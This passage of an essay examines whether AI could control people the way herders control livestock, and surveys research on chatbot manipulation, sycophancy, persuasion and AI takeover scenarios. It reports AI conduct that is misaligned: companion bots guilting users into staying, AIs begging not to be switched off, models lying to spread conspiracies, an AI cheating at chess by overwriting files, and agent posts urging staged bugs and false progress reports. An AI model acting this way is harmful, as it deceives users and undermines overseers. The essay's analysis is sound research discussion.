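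They also write that an AI that passed would see the danger of "domesticating" humans (manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy) and would avoid it. The scoring doesn't support this, because high scores for use and control are roughly what one would expect from an AI that was good at domesticating others. The written description also requires the AI to justify its behaviour morally, but the formula leaves this out.

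### Why an AI might steer people instead of killing them

An AI that needs people's labour, money or permission has good reason to keep them alive and cooperative. People run the power stations, make the computer chips and pay for both, and the company that operates an AI can switch it off. An AI that killed or frightened these people would risk losing its power, chips and funding, or being switched off. Like the Kelpie with the sheep, an AI in a data centre also has to rely on how people respond to it, because it has no body to push them with.

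An AI could use many of people's social responses, such as following one another, trusting those who are kind to them and looking after the helpless. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that an AI that cries "ouch!" or begs people not to turn it off is more likely to survive. Some people will protect it or want to give it rights, whether or not it can feel anything. If it can't, its plea works much like the dead lamb's skin that a shepherd fits over an orphaned lamb, because both imitate a sign that normally prompts care.

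A persuasive enough AI wouldn't need robots to take over a country. People could do the fighting, engineering and management for it, and to an outsider it would look as though one group of people had defeated another. The AI might not have to be more intelligent than people, since people have manipulated and enslaved one another throughout history without being more intelligent than their victims.

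Persuasion could also cause trouble well before an AI could do anything like this. Advertisers and political campaigns already test which messages work on which groups, and recommendation systems choose much of the news that people see. Chatbots can also persuade people. They can talk to millions of them, and their makers can learn from the conversations. Persuasion may well improve gradually, and people's defences will probably improve too. But if people become even slightly worse at working out what is true, they will also be slightly worse at noticing that an AI is steering them.

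Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, use the word "domestication" for a future in which people give up much of their control over the world and, at best, have only their most basic biological needs met. They argue that this could happen without a hostile AI. Simple, predictable wants are easier to satisfy than complicated ones, so an AI that tries to give people what they want may end up simplifying their wants. They expect social goals to be easier to change than needs such as hunger. People might not notice, because feeling in control is different from being in control. According to one theory they describe, the feeling arises when an action has the result the brain predicted, regardless of who influenced the choice of action.

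Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with simulations of a person choosing 10,000 times among four options. In the first, the options give 1, 4, 10 and 100 points on 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent of attempts respectively, so each averages one point per attempt. The person chooses at random, and an AI tries to learn from the results which option is best. It should favour none of them, but it ranks the third option highest 31 per cent of the time and the fourth only 18 per cent.

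In later simulations, the value that the person places on each option drifts at random. Without an AI, the person keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add an AI that knows the person's values and truthfully recommends the option it expects the person to value most. Each recommendation also raises that option's value by one two-hundredth of the size of the random changes. Over time, one option crowds out the other three.

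Such small nudges can matter because they all push the same way. Over 10,000 steps, they add up to 10,000 ÷ 200 = 50 times the size of one random change. Random changes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them, all the same size, typically total about √10,000 = 100 times the size of one. The nudges can therefore grow to about half the size of the random drift. They also tend to make any early lead larger, because the AI recommends whatever is already ahead.

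But the result depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated person does not get bored, ask a friend or learn to distrust the AI, whereas even dogs learn to ignore a person who points them to worse food. Mitelut and colleagues also found that a firm limit on how far the AI could shift the values kept more options open. The simulation shows that an honest AI could narrow people's choices, but gives little idea of how likely this is.

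In another illustration, an AI looks after a mouse in a small grid. It removes the dangerous squares and then others, until the mouse has only what it needs to survive. This is closer to fencing animals in than to herding them. Some people might accept such a safe and simple life, and Mitelut and colleagues concede that people already give up some freedoms to live together. They ask who would have the right to make that choice for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all control could ever be safe.

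### Dogs, babies and who controls whom

The less intelligent party can also control the more intelligent one by social means. *The canine model of AGI*, a post on economist Tyler Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, points out that dogs and babies already get people to do a great deal for them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things at least as well as people. Cowen says people buy toys, clothes and surgery for dogs because dogs evolved to be lovable. People helped friendly dogs to breed and often killed nasty ones, so dogs did better by getting along with people than by attacking them.

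Cowen suggests that the same could happen with chatbots. The ones that please people most will spread through recommendations and marketing, people will grow fond of them, and companies will eventually sell products meant to please people's chatbots. People might spend too much on their chatbots, but he thinks both could benefit.

This is reassuring only if the AI stays in the dog's position. A dog may get surgery and toys, but its owner is still what Wynne calls "super-dominant". A chatbot that had a dog's charm and also managed its owner's money and chose their news would have much more power than any dog.

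Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, would instead put people in the position of a baby and AI in the position of its mother. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, reports that he argues a baby controlling its mother is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He wants developers to give AI systems a maternal instinct, so that they protect people and mostly don't want to lose the instinct. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother* reports that he repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026 and added that only AIs with this instinct could protect people from rogue ones.

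Sheep suggest some of the difficulties with giving AI a maternal instinct. A ewe drives away lambs that she doesn't recognise as her own, so a motherly AI might protect some people at the expense of everyone else. Shepherds can also trick a ewe into feeding the wrong lamb. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that developers are also very far from being able to build such an instinct precisely.

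Hinton has also described the reverse case. According to TechCentral.ie, he suggested that superintelligent AI could control people as an adult controls a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets. Both kinds of control can exist in the same family, where a small child can get a parent out of bed by crying and the parent can get the child into the car with sweets. Who gets their way on important matters depends mostly on who controls the food, the money and the doors.

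### How people differ from livestock

Herders could tie up or kill their animals from the start, and much of their control was material. An AI that could only talk would lack this power, though it might gain it through the people who run the police, the banks and the prisons. It would first have to control those people by social means before it could control the rest by force, and social control of animals has rarely lasted without material control.

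Animals also can't talk, form organisations or make laws, which is probably the most important difference between livestock and people. A dog that has learned to distrust one person's pointing can't warn other dogs, whereas people who discover that an AI has deceived them can tell millions of others and pass a law against it. However, this ability to organise will protect people only if they can still agree on what is happening. Language also gives a manipulator many more methods, such as false promises about next year, which a sheep couldn't understand. An AI could also steer an organisation through a few of its members, much as the French researchers moved 31 ewes by training one.

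Language also makes it possible to bargain. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that ants could do useful jobs in places too small for people, if we could explain the work and agree a price with them. She disputes the usual explanation for why we don't trade with ants, which is that they have nothing we need and couldn't stop us from taking it if they did. People sometimes say that a powerful AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants, but we can talk to an AI, so we could trade with it openly. An AI that paid people fairly and told them the truth would not be manipulating them, and domestication would be a poor model of the relationship.

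Breeding is the part of domestication that applies least well to people. Ten generations were enough to change Belyaev's foxes noticeably, but ten human generations last about 250 years, so what Mitelut and colleagues describe is closer to taming. That makes "domestication" an imprecise name but does little to lessen the worry, because most social means of control don't depend on breeding. Developers can also change an AI much faster than anyone could breed people, so they can fit it to the responses people already have, much as shepherds bred dogs that were good at moving sheep.

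Another objection is that people design AI systems, whereas sheep didn't design shepherds. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that people are domesticating AI. Developers decide which systems to keep and develop further, and they can select for docility and obedience as Belyaev selected for tameness. They also train a model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, which is more like breeding from existing animals than building a machine from parts.

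Hendrycks doubts that developers have such a free choice. He argues that competition pushes them to select whatever makes an AI more competitive, and that people may come to depend on some systems too heavily to replace them, as has happened with the internet. Selecting for AI that pleases people also has risks, because people like many things that are bad for them.

### Whether an AI would want control

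Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, sees no reason to expect an AI to want to control people, though the domestication model may seem to require this. Animals try to dominate each other because they evolved to compete for scarce resources. People select AI systems for their usefulness, which makes the systems submissive and, if anything, too eager to please. Heylighen adds that if the electricity failed, an AI would stop working and do nothing to restore it.

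Boudry takes a similar view in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He accepts that Darwinian selection can make both computers and living things selfish, but thinks instrumental convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

Hinton, by contrast, expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. Boudry's essay quotes a short version of this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead."

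Heylighen replies that people who make such arguments imagine an AI that calculates how best to achieve a single, precisely defined goal. He considers this impossible in the real world, where too many things interact for any computer to evaluate every outcome. He thinks an AI can tell what matters only because it has absorbed human values from human writing. But people can't evaluate every outcome either, and they still notice that money and power are useful for many purposes. Rogelberg also mentions studies in which AI systems schemed against people's goals, or cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files, without needing an evolved desire for dominance.

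An AI may also steer people without having control as a goal. In the simulations by Mitelut and colleagues, the AI's only goal is to help. Chatbots could become harder to give up because people keep choosing the ones they enjoy most, much as the first dogs probably became tamer without anyone planning it.

The wish to control people could also come from other people. A shepherd uses a sheepdog to pen sheep for purposes that don't interest the dog. A company or government could similarly use an obedient AI to steer everyone else, and the submissiveness that Heylighen finds reassuring would make this easier.

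### What happened to horses after engines

An AI that keeps people alive because it needs them may stop when it no longer needs them. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, uses the horse to explore this possibility. For most of the nearly 6,000 years in which people relied on horses, economic growth increased demand for them. Some people predicted that canals, railways or bicycles would make horses obsolete, and for a long time they were wrong. Railways replaced horses on long journeys, but traffic grew so much that people needed more horses for short ones.

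Demand for horses collapsed only when machines could do almost everything a horse could. This took lorries, combine harvesters and good roads to farms. In the United States, the number of horses, ponies and donkeys peaked at more than 25 million in 1920 and fell to about 3 million by 1970.

Lowenstein argues that people were still fond of horses, but not fond enough to keep using huge amounts of land to grow feed for them. He thinks an AI with its own goals would have a similar incentive to use resources that people need, even if it had nothing against people. He doesn't expect trade with people or competition between AIs to prevent this, and recommends dramatically slowing or halting the development of advanced AI.

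The history of horses is a good reason not to be too reassured by the new work that earlier technology created for people. Demand for horses also rose through the early Industrial Revolution, which gave little warning that it would later fall. This history also suggests that the three models can describe stages of one relationship. People domesticated horses for their work, and when they no longer needed that work, they took back the land that had fed the horses, which is closer to habitat destruction.

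The comparison is limited because people have powers that horses lacked. People own property, while horses never owned the land that grew their feed. People also decide for themselves whether to have children, while owners could reduce the number of horses just by breeding fewer. These powers would help only if people kept them, and an AI might use the years in which it needed people to persuade them to give some away.

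Dogs fared better. Most pet dogs no longer herd, hunt or guard, but people still keep them for company, and a dog costs much less to feed than a horse. A domesticated population can therefore outlast its usefulness if the stronger party enjoys its company and gives up little to keep it. Hinton's proposal is in effect an attempt to make AI value people for their own sake.

### What comparisons with animals can show

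A more general objection to all these comparisons is that people tend to choose whichever animal suits their conclusion. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may compare it to a baby chimpanzee that could attack its keepers when it grows up, without giving a reason for choosing a chimpanzee over a golden retriever. A vivid comparison can also make people think they understand how AI will behave when they only have a mental image. Unlike any wild animal, AI systems learn from human writing and speak human languages, and people test them and select them for particular jobs. On this view, it would be better to argue from specific facts about AI than from comparisons with animals.

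This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses sheep to predict what AI will do. But nobody can observe future AI systems yet, so forecasters have to reason from something else, even if only from current systems and their recent progress. Reasoning from current systems also involves assumptions, which can be harder to spot than those in a comparison with sheep.

The objection is weaker when domestication is used to model how one party gets another to act than when it is used to model what happens to the weaker party. Used the first way, it suggests specific questions, such as whether people follow an AI that seems friendly, or whether persuading a few members of a group is enough to get the rest to follow. Researchers can test these ideas on people directly, without assuming that people are like sheep.

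Domestication is a much weaker model of outcomes, because the same method of control can have very different results. People can use an early bond to lead a crane along its migration route or a lamb to slaughter. A dog can drive a flock to fresh grass one day and to a lorry the next. Even if an AI could steer people that easily, what happened to them would depend on what part they played in the goals of the AI, or of whoever controlled it, and for how long.

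## Evidence that AI systems can use people's social instincts

A chatbot can influence people by being good company or by telling them something they didn't know. Only the first closely resembles leading a hand-reared lamb, so support for the domestication model has to come from experiments in which researchers can separate the two kinds of influence. Most researchers were studying other questions, but some of their results help to separate them.

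### Saying goodbye to a companion chatbot

Some people become attached to chatbots. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai sell companionship, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) mentions users who report friendships, mentorships and romances with them. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, some users reacted as if they were grieving. Companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have a reason to use such attachment to keep people talking.

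In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. Across three collections of real conversations, about 12 to 23 per cent contained a farewell, even though users can close an app without saying goodbye. Among the longest conversations, more than half contained one.

The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent in Chai to 59 per cent in PolyBuzz. None of the replies did this in the sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support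 users' wellbeing.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six messages, and people could leave or stay up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time people stayed (seconds) | Average number of messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
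| A promise of one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the polite goodbye did. The plea, which is the most similar to an abandoned lamb's cry, had the smallest effect. The promise of one more thing had by far the largest effect, and questionnaire answers suggest that it worked by making people curious, which a stranger could also do. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies, but guilt and enjoyment explained none of them.

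The researchers read 250 conversations in which the user had sent at least one more message after saying goodbye, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. In 43 per cent the user was polite about it, and one person reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". People evidently bring some of their social habits to a conversation with software, but it is less clear whether these habits count as instincts, since parents have to teach children to say goodbye properly.

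Fifteen minutes is also very little time to form a bond. A plea might work much better on someone who has talked to the same chatbot every night for a year, or it might irritate them. In the last experiment, manipulative replies made people more inclined to stop using the app, and needy or coercive replies had the strongest effect.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

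The assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. If warmth and intimacy attached people to a chatbot as feeding attaches a lamb to a ewe, the engaging voice or the personal conversations would probably have produced more dependence. Four weeks may have been too short for this effect to appear.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. Using the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Those who trusted the chatbot and felt drawn to it were also more dependent on it, and again the cause could run either way. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how they would have fared without one. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which a companion chatbot reduced loneliness, apparently because people felt heard.

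Neither study tests a human counterpart of imprinting or of a puppy's socialisation period, because the participants in both were adults. Teenagers may be the more important case. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly a third of teenagers in the United States say they have talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". A proper test would have to follow children for years, and randomly giving some of them an artificial companion would raise much the same ethical problem as rearing puppies without people.

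### Flattery as a reward

Cheng and colleagues mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models requests for advice and counted how often the replies approved of what the person had done or planned to do. The models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of requests consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other members had judged the writers of these posts to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old, so today's rate may be quite different.

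Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter them or not to. On a seven-point scale, those with the flattering chatbot were afterwards about one point more certain that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

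These effects are sizeable for one conversation, but they are based only on what people said they would do. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the blunter chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people less sure of themselves.

Flattery would work like a trainer's treat if it brought people back for more. People said they would come back, but the researchers did not check whether they did. Flattery's effect on people's judgement may have little to do with reward. If an apparently neutral adviser tells someone they behaved well, that person has some evidence that they did, even if it is bad evidence. Consistent with this, flattery swayed people more if they thought the adviser was objective, and a warm, human-sounding style made no difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. If people were responding to flattery as they would to a friend's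 affection, the style should probably have mattered.

It also made no difference whether the researchers said a reply came from a person or an AI. Approval evidently affects people even when they don't believe it comes from a person, which is a reason to doubt that labelling AI replies would protect them.

### Deference to AI advice

People may follow an AI because they treat it as a superior, which would correspond to rank in domesticated animals. The closest test of this is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47 per cent right, slightly worse than guessing. Each person then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, usually an AI instructed to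 argue for a particular answer.

When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they soon learned which advisers to trust. They followed an AI 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, an AI persuaded them 48 per cent of the time if it was always wrong and 38 per cent if it was always right. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

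Rank is a poor explanation for this. A subordinate horse gives way to a dominant one at the hay, however reliable the dominant horse is. These people gave way only until they found out that the adviser was wrong, much as dogs stop following a person who has pointed to an empty container. The human advisers were other participants, who may have known no more than the people they were advising, so trusting them less was sensible. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, and flattery has more to do with friendliness than with authority.

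*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) suggests another reason why people give in to an AI. In the studies, people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and were persuaded more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed in advance, so they gave in less out of deference than because they saw little point in trying to change it.

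None of these studies tested rank properly, because none had the AI and the person trying to get the same thing, and none had people who kept yielding even though they knew the AI was mistaken.

### Following a crowd

People sometimes follow a group even when they can see that it is wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had volunteers compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The volunteers went along with the actors about a third of the time. In 2018, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues ran a similar test with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not.

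If adults ignore a crowd they know is artificial, an AI-made crowd would have to pass for human to influence them. This is easy to attempt online. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that covert influence operations reportedly use it to hold conversations with the public. But we can infer little about an operation's effect from its existence.

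Experiments in which each person talks to a single chatbot can't show whether a false majority would influence people. The French experiments with trained ewes suggest what to vary: how many artificial accounts take a position, how many real people are in the group, and how many accounts disagree with the rest. Researchers would also have to keep the arguments the same, because a hundred accounts usually make more points than one, and people might be responding to the points rather than the number of accounts.

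Sheep also move because they are frightened. The closest thing to a threat in the chatbot experiments was Jessie's description of grabbing the user's arm. About a third of the people who replied to it objected, and one asked whether Jessie was threatening them. Sheep run from a harmless dog for years, but these people could tell immediately that Jessie couldn't physically grab them.

### Persuasion by argument

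AI is much better at changing minds when it argues. In experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with either an AI or a human persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000.

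The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards, they still moved people's views by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

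The AI's lead over the coached debaters depended on its speed and the length of its replies, not on any special charm. It wrote replies of 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of such claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far the different groups of persuaders, human and AI, moved people.

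*Just the Facts* (2026) also suggests that AI can persuade people mainly through facts and arguments rather than through their social responses. In its experiments, an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed. An AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by nearly 12 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds didn't noticeably weaken the effect. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did far worse, but it should have done reasonably well if people's social responses caused most of the effect.

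Unlike sheep, people can be influenced by arguments and information, and an AI that uses these may be doing what a good teacher or a newspaper does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that definition, an AI could be more persuasive than any human debater without controlling people the way humans control livestock.

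People are bad at judging the reasons an AI gives them. In the British experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt it had lied. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models talk to 3,996 Americans about conspiracy theories that the participants were unsure of. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in a theory as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than against it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling a model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

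An AI that invents evidence manipulates people by giving them a false expectation about the world, much as a farmer lures animals with an empty feed bucket. This can work without people responding to the AI as a companion, parent or rival. Persuasion alone, even when dishonest, therefore doesn't support the domestication model.

The two overlap somewhat. Slowing the AI down also made people feel somewhat less understood, and a long list of arguments may impress people who don't weigh any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also had professional canvassers compete with an AI to raise money for Save the Children from people who had just earned a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. People rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so warmth may have helped, but they also rated it higher on everything else.

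### How far persuasion reaches outside experiments

The effect of a conversation with an AI fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of an AI's immediate effect on political opinions remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fundraising experiment, neither effect remained after about four and a half months.

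People also have to agree to the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

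Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

This result is reassuring about the risk of a chatbot steering a country without anybody noticing. However, the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise economic policy, which most people probably don't do very often, so the experiment partly compared a little persuasion with a lot. If the open conversation came shortly before the final survey, its effect also had little time to fade. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might be more persuasive, though people would be more likely to notice. The experiment also tested hidden argument, so it provides little evidence about a chatbot that people had grown fond of and wanted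 to please.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that election campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using AI with visible success if it were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments. Such success could be hard to see, but the results from Velez and colleagues suggest why there may be little of it. People can close a chat window or never open it, whereas a dog can start herding sheep without their consent.

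### Company design, training and an AI's own aims

In nearly all the persuasion experiments, the AI systems did what researchers told them to do. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade, and Velez and colleagues built one that argued covertly. These experiments measure what an AI can do on request, but provide almost no evidence about whether an AI would influence people for its own aims.

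Company design is a more likely explanation for the clinging replies to users' goodbyes. The apps that produced these replies earn more when people stay longer, and Flourish, the one app that never produced them, was designed for wellbeing. But Flourish is only one app, and the researchers saw only the replies, not the instructions behind them. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, so some of the possessive ones may reflect their creators' taste in romance more than a business plan. The companies could presumably still stop these characters from clinging, as Flourish's record suggests.

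An AI model could learn to flatter people even if its developers didn't ask for it and the model has no wish to be liked. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which replies are better, so if people prefer replies that agree with them, training will favour agreement. Cheng and colleagues argue that this creates a feedback loop, because flattering models also keep users coming back, so companies have little reason to change them. Their experiments support only the first step, that people prefer and trust a flattering chatbot. Researchers could test the rest by training two copies of a model, one on users' immediate approval and the other on their opinion of the advice a month later, and comparing how much each one flatters.

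What to do about an effect depends on its source. A regulator can forbid a company to write guilt-inducing farewells, but flattery learned in training will return with the next model unless the developer changes what it rewards. An AI with its own aims would be harder to deal with than either, because it might behave well while anyone was checking.

### What AI agents write about people

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, might offer more direct evidence of such aims. Since 2026, many have posted on Moltbook, a social network for agents. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) examined more than a million posts and as many comments by about 103,000 agents. They searched for sentences that generalise about humans and used another model, GPT-5.1, to classify them.

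Of 5,248 sentences that judged humans as a group, about two-thirds were about competence, and most of those were unfavourable, describing humans as slow, forgetful and unable to check what agents do. A small number of posts discuss how to manage the person an agent works for. They describe that person as dependent and easy to steer, and recommend staging bugs, falsely reporting progress, delaying replies or mirroring the person's emotions. Other posts complain about human supervision, and one calls it a leash.

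These posts read like plans for the sort of control that a shepherd has over sheep. Mirroring someone's emotions to keep them compliant would be a social means of control by any definition. But the posts don't show that any agent has done these things, or that they would work. Nobody compared the posts with records of how the same agents treated their users, where evidence of a real plan would appear.

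The posts aren't good evidence of intentions either. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be stylised or follow a persona, which an agent's owner may have given it. Language models have also learned from a lot of fiction about machines that resent their makers, and a social network for machines could easily prompt them to imitate it. The researchers started with posts that mentioned hostility to humans and then looked for themes, so the number they found doesn't show how common such ideas are among agents.

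Xu and colleagues still consider the posts a safety problem, because other agents read them and sometimes reply with approval. Of 36 posts that called humans "meatbags" or something similar and had received comments, 11 had a commenter who used the same kind of word, and five of those commenters had never used one before. These numbers are too small to establish that agents pick up contempt from one another, and the commenters may only have been matching the tone of the conversation. A researcher could test this by showing some agents such posts and others neutral ones, then giving both groups ordinary work for real users and checking whether the first group reports its progress less honestly.
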